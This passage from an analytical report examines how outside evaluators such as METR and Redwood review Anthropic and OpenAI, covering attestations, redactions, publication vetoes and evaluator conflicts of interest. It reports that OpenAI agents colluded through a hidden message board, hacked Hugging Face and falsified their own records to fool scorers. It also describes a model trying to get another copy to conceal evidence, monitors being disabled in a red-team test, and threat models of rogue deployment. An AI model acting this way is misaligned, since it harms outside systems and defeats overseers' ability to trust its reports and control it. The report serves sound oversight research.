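Without such a list, a company can omit an awkward fact without lying, but once it has confirmed the last item, the same omission makes its statement false. A specific request can also make the company check something it had assumed. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This mattered because such pressure could teach a model to leave bad motives out of its reasoning, which was METR's main worry. Nothing suggests that Anthropic gave the first answer in bad faith.

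METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and allowed METR to contact other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had managed to interview one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check on a list that covers training, testing and monitoring, since few employees would know about all three. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had grown between models, which METR used to judge how much the models' capabilities might differ.

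An attestation can't rule out problems the company doesn't know about. Several items on the checklist cover only known problems, such as any "known reason" for the chain of thought to look misleadingly innocent, so a company that has missed a problem can still truthfully confirm those items. The value of an attestation also depends on how thoroughly the company has looked. A statement that monitors have found no sabotage means much less if they cover only a tenth of the activity. In March 2026 METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding tool, from 10% coverage to nearly 100%.

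Readers had less evidence than METR did, because METR could publish the checklist but not Anthropic's answers, or even which items the company had confirmed.

### Redactions and the right to veto

Anthropic could withhold information from its own reports and from METR's reviews of them. For the company's reports, METR told readers what kind of information was missing, whether the stated reasons were fair, whether the benefits of secrecy outweighed the harm to the public, and whether any redaction was important to METR's disagreements.

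In 2025 METR found that only two redactions were material to its assessment. One covered the estimates of computing power, and the other covered some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Anthropic followed METR's recommendation to summarise the withheld material in the public text. Readers could not check the estimates but knew that METR's view of the models' capabilities depended on them. The March 2026 report contained five redactions, and METR wrote that the hidden passages did not greatly influence its conclusions. METR also corrected the label on one redaction, which Anthropic had attributed to public safety alone when operational security was also a reason.

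This assurance covers only the gaps that Anthropic marked. Anthropic also told METR things in private correspondence that it left out of its report, and METR did not review whether the report should have included them. In one case, Anthropic disclosed that a test of the model's skill at secretly completing side tasks had methodological problems, so the model was probably less skilled than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

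Anthropic had more power over METR's own reviews, and could veto publication of those from March and May 2026. It did not use the veto, and the only redaction was one minor point that METR reworded to reveal less about the model's training. But the public sees only the reviews that a company allows to be published, so these are weak evidence of how Anthropic would have treated a damaging one. Anthropic did let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so if it had blocked one, people would have had reason to ask what had happened to it.

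The terms had changed by November, when METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, so the right to redact did not keep an unwelcome judgement from the public.

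Anthropic's redactions to the November review prevented readers from seeing some of the evidence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the review was part of a larger study, for which METR interviewed staff and analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been a year earlier, but the redactions limited how METR could convey more detailed estimates. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's acknowledgement that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. METR had seen far more evidence than it had for the March review, but readers had to take part of its reasoning on trust, whereas they could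 follow nearly all of the March reasoning without the hidden material.

Readers also need to know how much access the reviewers had for each review. About two weeks before the November study, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another section of the same report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their work "relatively lightweight" and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the employee-like access that Anthropic described in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic could veto this review too.

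### The Frontier Risk Report

On 19 May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, describes the report's subject as the risk of losing control of frontier models. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, defined as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It tested the companies' most capable internal models and obtained non-public information about them, partly through a questionnaire that asked the companies to respond to key claims.

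METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, lists as evidence both what the companies told METR and what tests could establish.

| Subject | Information from the companies | Evidence from tests |
|---|---|---|
| What agents can do | How the companies use agents internally | Six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenge tasks |
| Whether agents would attempt harm | Incidents reported privately, the incentives in training, and the companies' own red teaming | Cheating in METR's tasks and evaluations |
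| Whether their written reasoning can be trusted | Model architecture, and statements about how the companies trained the reasoning | Performance without written reasoning on four benchmarks, and experiments on misleading reasoning |
| Whether monitors would stop them | Descriptions of monitoring, and cases of misleading reasoning | An attack by a METR researcher on Anthropic's monitors |

METR could test a model's abilities, but no test of a finished model can establish how the company trained it. On training, METR had the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. These statements matter because a model trained to write reasoning that looks clear and sensible might write it to satisfy the monitor while acting for other reasons. However, the statements ruled out only intentional training. Anthropic's mistaken answer in 2025 concerned pressure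 on the chain of thought that the company had at first thought negligible, and any of the four companies could have made a similar mistake while its statement remained true.

METR checked Anthropic's monitoring most closely. One of its researchers spent weeks inside the company with access to internal systems, and attacked the monitoring software as a misbehaving model might. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the notes and brainstorming behind the attack, so a real model would have found it harder. METR reports no comparable exercise at the other three companies, so it relied more on what they told it about their monitors.

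METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of none that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Its record of incidents drew on public reports, its own tests and private reports from the companies. The private reports depended on how much each company had noticed and was willing to share, so a company with poor monitoring could have looked safer because it had less to report.

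### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied updated answers on the questionnaire's key claims. It also gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw chain of thought, and instructions for running the model in OpenAI's coding software. METR had more access than an ordinary user but still worked from outside the company.

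METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, so the estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts. It was about 11 hours if they counted as failures, more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours if they were discarded. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Deeper access to the model could not solve the problem, because the uncertainty came from the tasks and from how to score a model that exploits them.

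METR then had to rely on other evidence, namely the long-term trend in AI capabilities and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded from these that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. One of the main conclusions of this outside evaluation therefore depended partly on OpenAI's own measurements.

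OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found this reassuring, reasoning that a company that catches and reports such behaviour would probably catch worse. This argument is much less reassuring about a model that has learned to hide its misbehaviour than about one that misbehaves openly. METR said it might worry more if future models showed far fewer problems, since they could have learned to evade detection. It added that ordinary testing before release can't settle this, because that would require deep access to internal systems.

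METR conducted the evaluation under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone in response to the review. Legally, though, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR disclosed this and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The warning was justified because an informal understanding is most likely to break down when a finding would seriously harm the company.

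### Testing an attestation

An outsider's request for records can reveal more than a company's own account, as it did with Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts before disclosing three incidents in July 2026. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff were assembling transcripts for METR in August when they found a further set with internet access that the search had missed. This set contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system.

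If METR had asked Anthropic in July to attest that there had been only three incidents, Anthropic could have done so in good faith. METR's March review of Opus 4.6 could not consider the January incident because Anthropic had not yet found it. The company has since screened about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the screen flagged, and found no other case of similar or greater severity. This is much stronger evidence than the July search, but it depends on the initial screen having flagged the right transcripts.

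Anthropic found the missing transcripts by chance, but an evaluator can make such discoveries more likely. It should get the company's attestation before choosing which records to inspect, so that the company can't tailor the attestation to the records it expects to show. Suppose a company attests that training never rewarded or penalised a model's written reasoning. The evaluator could ask for a full list of the training environments (the simulated tasks the model practised on), pick 100 at random, and read the scoring code to see whether the scorer received the reasoning.

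The evaluator could then add environments that the company knows least about. For example, while METR was reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic told it that an automated scan for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of environments. Anthropic's staff did a basic review of those by hand, which substantially reduced METR's uncertainty, but an evaluator free to choose environments would have good reason to start with them.

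If the evaluator picks the 100 environments at random and finds them all clean, it is unlikely that more than about 3% of all the environments are faulty. Even that may be too many, since a few faulty environments might be enough to teach a model a bad habit. If the company picks them, clean results show only that it has 100 clean environments. The company may also refuse to produce some records, and the public learns of this only if the evaluator is free to report it. When OpenAI declines to give an attestation, Apollo Research's terms there, as Zvi quotes them, allow Apollo to report it.

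An evaluator who can't query the training system directly also has to accept the company's claim that its list of environments is complete, and that claim itself needs checking.

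## Two METR and Redwood reviews at OpenAI in summer 2026

METR encountered this problem of incomplete records at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when it and Redwood Research conducted two reviews whose dates overlapped. One team reconstructed what OpenAI's agents had done in the attack on Hugging Face, and the other examined the system that monitors the company's agents. Like embedded evaluators, both teams worked on OpenAI's premises and could ask for material, but they stayed for days or weeks rather than permanently.

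### The attack and the investigators

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Many received tasks that were impossible because of errors in the benchmark, and they looked for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave one another messages in an internal store of software packages, began to cooperate, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were operating under reduced safeguards, and the main driver was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

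Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. OpenAI later dismissed its contact for the investigation. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

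On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a recurrence.

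METR had called for a much larger investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would address the causes. METR acknowledged this could take weeks or months and that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner.

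### Completing the record

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. They relied mainly on a copy of the message board and transcripts of individual agents, including the agents' raw chain of thought. OpenAI supplied both and gave them more material at each visit.

| Visit | Transcripts | Entries from the message board | What the investigators could conclude |
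|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | How agents reasoned, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | The course of the large joint projects, and that agents had falsified some records |

On the second visit, the investigators tested how complete the transcripts were by drawing 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they found the agent for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and found the agent for a quarter of them. Allowing for some missed matches, the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

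OpenAI then invited the investigators back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that had used the main board. This time, in a sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six only to an agent. They concluded that the agents in their final set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The transcripts contained a little over 90% of that activity, because many had gaps or broke off early. But with a sample of 100, the true share of messages from missing agents could still be nearly 5%.

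The investigators learned from the additional transcripts that PHASEONE, a word that appeared all over the board, was part of the name of an agent that had been assigning work to hundreds of others. They had previously taken the word for a stage in one of the agents' projects.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI tried to hide anything. It assembled the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's infrastructure, which was a reasonable way to find important ones quickly. When the investigators proposed a wider collection on 3 August, OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing transcripts because gathering the rest would take substantial time. If the investigators had left for good after the two days originally planned, they would have had to publish using less than a third of the evidence.

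The test compares the transcripts only with the main board, and the final search selected agents by their use of that board. The transcripts could therefore omit an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board, and the test would not detect the omission. The investigators found agents exchanging files elsewhere, though their scans suggested that these exchanges were a small minority of the communication.

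The investigators also had to trust OpenAI about the start of the agreed period. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the package store. OpenAI attested that it had erased the messages on the old copy and that the investigators were missing no critical steps from those days. OpenAI copied the board with the later messages on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but could not rule it out.

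### What the outsiders added

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of those involved were copies of the internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had already described the message board on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference, and SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* says the outside reviewers expanded on that account. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) therefore overstates how surprising the findings were when it contrasts them with an earlier belief that one or two agents had been responsible.

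The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program scoring their tasks worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way. According to an AI classifier, 97 of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and this was the main motive for around 60%. Around 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators had no time to inspect these classifications carefully.

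The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set it up to read transcripts, so they could have submitted their answers and received full marks. Their goal still matters for safety, because an agent that is only trying to get the answers has no further reason to cheat once it has them, whereas one that is trying to make its work look honest has a reason to tamper with the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, the agent made the record misstate what it had done. All the examples the investigators found were small tests of the method.

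OpenAI published its own report on the same day. It ran to 37 pages and the outside reviewers' report to 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's report covered much of what the agreed scope had excluded from the outside review. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) recounts its disclosure that agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI found evidence that its training might have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident. This may be the most important finding in either report for preventing another attack, and the outside reviewers had no mandate to check it.

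The two reports agree on the main driver of the attack, but neither independently confirms the other. Wijk and colleagues used records that OpenAI had supplied, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that their work informed the company's analysis. They did not see that report before publication or try to confirm its claims. OpenAI also engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. Wijk and colleagues were more precise than OpenAI on some points. For example, OpenAI reported that some agents had tried to conceal their behaviour, and they found that this concealment was nearly always directed at automated scoring and security checks, and only rarely at people.

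OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the outside reviewers' report, but it had agreed at the outset that they could describe the scope and terms of their work. They could also tell readers that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI let them quote only 30 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others from their private report, which had contained more than 100.

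OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They acknowledged that METR depends on good working relationships with developers, and that they worried their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They wrote that these considerations affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher. The investigators said they stood by their substantive conclusions.

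A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticized OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" while taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates transport accidents. The criticism is fair about the scope but less fair about the records, since OpenAI eventually supplied over a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own investigation was still under way.

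### AI agents as readers of the evidence

The three investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts in six days because many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise the transcripts and pick out a small number of passages for people to inspect. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could but had to defer substantially to the agents, and they expect that errors remain in the published findings.

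The analysis agents' work was often incomplete, wrong or more confident than the evidence justified. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, an attacking agent wrote an innocent-sounding description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. The investigators believe that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

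The investigation also had a conflict of interest, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which was reading the evidence, was one of the two models in the attack. The investigators noticed no case in which it lied to them, but they were not confident they would have detected one. Using a model from another company would have reduced this problem, but OpenAI would probably have had to give up control of confidential transcripts.

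All this weakens negative findings much more than positive ones. If an analysis agent reports that an attacker falsified a record, a person can check the transcript, but a report that it found nothing gives no passage to check, so its reliability depends on the search. Suppose a search catches each instance of some behaviour 80% of the time, and its misses are independent. The chance of missing all of ten instances is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, while the chance of missing a single instance is one in five. But if the behaviour takes a form that the model does not recognise, the misses are not independent, and the search could miss all ten instances as easily as one.

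An early search for deception missed the falsified records. The investigators found the 96 transcripts only after they ran a search designed to detect tampering, and they know of cases that this search also missed. More thorough falsification would have been harder to find.

The finding that no agent warned a human is therefore fairly reliable as a description of the group. A search of every transcript found only three to six agents that considered doing so, and it is unlikely to have missed a common behaviour. The investigators are rightly more cautious about whether any agent rewrote earlier parts of its own transcript. They found no successful attempt, but a successful rewrite could have erased the evidence that it happened.

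The evidence that nothing else happened is even weaker. The investigators ran 12 searches across the full set of transcripts, each for a behaviour they had thought of in advance, and did not have time to read much of the output from three of them. They also asked an agent to look for anything interesting, but many of its claims did not hold up. An evaluator with more time could estimate the miss rate by planting invented examples among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds, but the estimate would only cover the kinds of behaviour that someone had thought to plant.

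The investigation did very little to check OpenAI's compliance, because its seven questions were about the agents' conduct, not the company's. They did not include the question Nathan Calvin had asked in July, whether one of OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level, even though the investigators were reading evidence relevant to it.

The investigators did much better on blind spots. They established how much was missing from the evidence OpenAI had first assembled, and persuaded the company to supply most of it. But the agreed dates prevented them from following up everything they noticed. After 13 July, another group of agents rediscovered the message board and began using it, and the investigators did not investigate this because it was out of scope.

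### The review of OpenAI's monitoring

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood also examined OpenAI's internal monitoring system, with one researcher each. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, they aimed to estimate how much of the OpenAI agents' activity the system monitored and to learn whether agents could, in principle, disable or get around it. The review was also a pilot for giving outsiders deep access to a company's internal systems.

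Reuters reported that the researchers could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. Escorts accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. These precautions address AI companies' worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. But staff may speak less freely in front of an escort, and a company that supplies the devices may be able to see what its evaluators are looking at. These drawbacks probably matter less for a review of software than for one that depends on employees' willingness to criticise their employer.

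OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary became public on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary. Unlike the Hugging Face investigators, these researchers could not independently disclose the redactions. They expected greater transparency in future evaluations, and METR has since made another agreement with OpenAI.

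Keeping the details secret is reasonable, because a public description of a flaw in the monitoring could help an attacker or a misbehaving model. But this doesn't justify preventing evaluators from saying that a redaction exists or whether it affects their conclusions. Without such a statement, if the summary doesn't mention a problem, readers can't take that as evidence that the researchers didn't find one.

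The most useful public result on compliance is the researchers' estimate that about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring. This would refute a claim that OpenAI monitored all such traffic at the time. The estimate is less informative about how much traffic went unmonitored, because the ineligible share could have been anything from about 6% to 25%, and some of the eligible traffic may also have gone unchecked. It also describes the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding that system during the review.

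The review was more successful at finding blind spots, since the researchers found weaknesses that OpenAI had not known about. This is good evidence that outsiders with access to the code can find what a company's own staff have missed, even in a short visit. The review provides little evidence of how many weaknesses remain, though finding several in three weeks is a reason to expect more.

OpenAI said that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. This claim appears alongside the independent researchers' findings, but neither METR nor Redwood had verified the fixes. The claim also does not cover any weaknesses outside the production safeguards.

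To verify the fixes, a researcher would have to return, confirm that the original weaknesses were gone, and look for variations that the patches did not cover. An evaluator who stayed at the company could repeat the tests after each major change to the software, while a visitor has to rely on OpenAI to notice and report a failed fix.

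## Anthropic's evaluators: who pays and who approves the report

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced its first agreement with embedded evaluators. The agreement was with Accenture, a large consulting company that already helped its clients use Claude, although Amodei had named METR as the sort of organisation he had in mind. Four weeks later Anthropic let in a team from METR. Anthropic pays Accenture but not METR. It has given up the right to approve METR's reports but keeps that right over some other evaluators' reports.

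### The agreement with Accenture

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty's tasks include evaluating and red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic promised evaluators employee-like access, which it said they could use to verify safety commitments and find blind spots. But the listed tasks mostly concern models and safeguards, and Anthropic did not say which commitments Faculty would check against the company's records.

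Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. This is a forecast, not a contract price, so it does not show how much Anthropic will pay for evaluations of its own models. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. The agreement is not exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators and Accenture can work inside other developers. Anthropic also said it would keep training and releasing models during the work, so the evaluators' influence depends on persuading the company or informing the public.

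Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report their findings, and no settled system for funding them. In September, the public knew who would pay Faculty but not which records Faculty could read or whether Anthropic could stop it from publishing.

Anthropic does not think that developers should pay their evaluators in the long run. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic said it was paying Accenture because the work was important and urgent, but that eventually "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Anthropic (2026) had proposed this in June in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of recommendations for legislation. Under one version, developers would pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depended on the company it was judging.

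The framework also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the evaluator who will ask the least of it and judge it most generously. Anthropic suggested that government agencies could rate evaluators on qualities such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Anthropic itself chose Accenture. No agency was available to choose, and waiting for one could have taken years. That urgency is a fair reason for Anthropic to have chosen and paid an evaluator, but a weaker reason for choosing a business partner. Anthropic may have wanted a company large enough to build a big team quickly, which a nonprofit would find difficult.

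### The open letter's conditions

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Reuters put the number of signatories at more than 200 by October. The signatories set three minimum conditions for an evaluating organisation: frontier AI companies should not own or govern it, it should not have other significant business with them, and it should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

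Accenture meets the ownership condition because it is a separate, publicly traded company that no AI developer controls. But the condition does not cover an evaluator that owns part of the developer. In October, Anthropic addressed this by writing that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. This had become more pressing because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which would let almost anyone buy a stake in it.

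Accenture fails the condition on other business. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. TechInformed reported that Accenture would also make Claude Code available to tens of thousands of its developers. According to Stanciuc (2026), Accenture was Anthropic's largest Claude Code customer by the time of the evaluation agreement.

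This business could influence Faculty's findings more than the evaluation fee does. Accenture helps its clients build on Claude, so a report that Claude is unsafe could cost it future sales and alarm clients who already depend on the model. Accenture would face that risk even if a government paid for the evaluation, so Anthropic's preferred way of funding evaluators would not solve the problem. A strict barrier between Faculty and the consultants who sell Claude would help, but the same senior managers would still be responsible for both.

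Accenture has other suppliers, which makes it less dependent on Anthropic. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) noted that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, so it could move some clients to OpenAI's models if its relationship with Anthropic worsened. But this doesn't make Accenture neutral. If it goes on to evaluate OpenAI as well, it will be judging two competing partners, and readers of a harsh report on one could reasonably wonder whether the other had benefited.

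The announced terms do not tie Accenture's fee to what Faculty finds, so Accenture meets the last condition on a literal reading. The signatories did not object to developers paying evaluators as such. But an evaluator who hopes for five years of work knows that an unhappy client may end it after one, and research on auditors in other industries suggests that such pressure can affect their judgement. Anthropic would reduce this pressure if it promised to pay for a fixed period whatever the findings, or if it let someone else decide whether to renew the contract.

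### METR's funding and ties

METR meets the same three conditions more easily. It relies on donations and, according to The Straits Times, takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, which it planned to spend on projects including risk assessments, evaluations of monitoring systems and investigations of AI incidents. When Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, it was already discussing a trial of embedded evaluation with METR, and METR would pay for the trial.

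METR does accept help in kind, and discloses that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens, which it uses for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. This help can be worth a lot. The free model use in the Hugging Face investigation, for example, was worth $400,000. Access is even more valuable, because METR can't replace it with donations. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". If a company gave more access to evaluators whose reports it liked, it would in effect be rewarding them for their findings, even without paying them.

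Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence mainly because of its personal ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's statement about its funding answers only part of this criticism, because it covers AI companies and their executives but usually not investors in Anthropic or ordinary employees who own shares. Someone assessing the criticism would need to know whether any of METR's large donors has a stake in Anthropic, and whether the people reviewing the company have close friends, partners or recent colleagues there.

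METR also has an intellectual tie to Anthropic's approach. In September 2023, the month Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, METR published an article that set out the basic components of such policies and explained why it found them promising. METR might be slow to conclude that the idea had failed after supporting it so early. This is not evidence of bad faith, and METR's published criticisms of Anthropic's evidence suggest that it does not simply approve what the company does. But METR repeatedly agreed alongside those criticisms that the overall risk was low, and a sceptic could argue that it shares Anthropic's basic outlook even though it disputes the company's reasoning.

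Financial, commercial and social conflicts of interest need different remedies. A financial conflict arises when a developer pays for its own evaluation, as Anthropic does with Accenture, and a common fund would largely remove it. Accenture's commercial conflict comes from its other dealings with Anthropic, and would end only if it gave up that business or Anthropic chose another evaluator. The criticism of METR mainly concerns social conflicts, which arise from friendships, careers and shared beliefs, though donations from Anthropic's investors would add a financial one. Anthropic's framework suggests that evaluators disclose their funding, shareholdings, board seats and employment, and perhaps observe a waiting period before moving to a developer. These rules would reveal past employment more reliably than close friendships.

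Social ties probably harm the search for blind spots more than they harm compliance checks. A METR researcher with friends at Anthropic can still count the jobs missing from a monitoring log, and anyone who repeats the count should get the same number. But people who have worked on the same problems together for years tend to look for the same dangers. Faculty's staff, who see more of how ordinary businesses use AI, might notice something that METR would not think to investigate. Faculty also has more commercial reason than METR to play it down, so Anthropic's use of both is better than relying on either alone, provided both can publish what they find. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but also warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

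### The talks over publication

The researchers' letter also called for evaluators to have independent control of their findings, and Amodei had promised evaluators freedom from editorial control. But in October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were worried about trade secrets and had both still wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. One person said Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

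Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had told evaluators it had worked with before that they controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learned how its models operate and established a working relationship with the company. Reuters' account of what Anthropic wanted on 5 October depends on anonymous sources, but Anthropic confirmed in its reply that it meant to control some of the reports.

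A new evaluator may well misunderstand an unfamiliar system, and the developer's comments could prevent a mistake. That is a good reason to let the developer comment, but not to give it a right of approval, which would also let it block a correct report. The arrangement also gives new evaluators a reason to be agreeable, because they gain more freedom by building a good relationship with the company they are judging. Anthropic's terms for new evaluators fall short of what it wants the law to require. In its June framework, it recommended that, apart from protecting confidential information, evaluators "should generally not be restricted in what they can publish". They would even be free to criticise a developer's conduct during the review.

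The worry about secrets is reasonable, not least because thieves can target an outside organisation. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. According to Reuters, the companies discussed having their own employees observe embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Such a bar would do little harm if it applied only to individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would prevent an evaluator such as METR from comparing several companies and Accenture from carrying out its plan to evaluate other developers.

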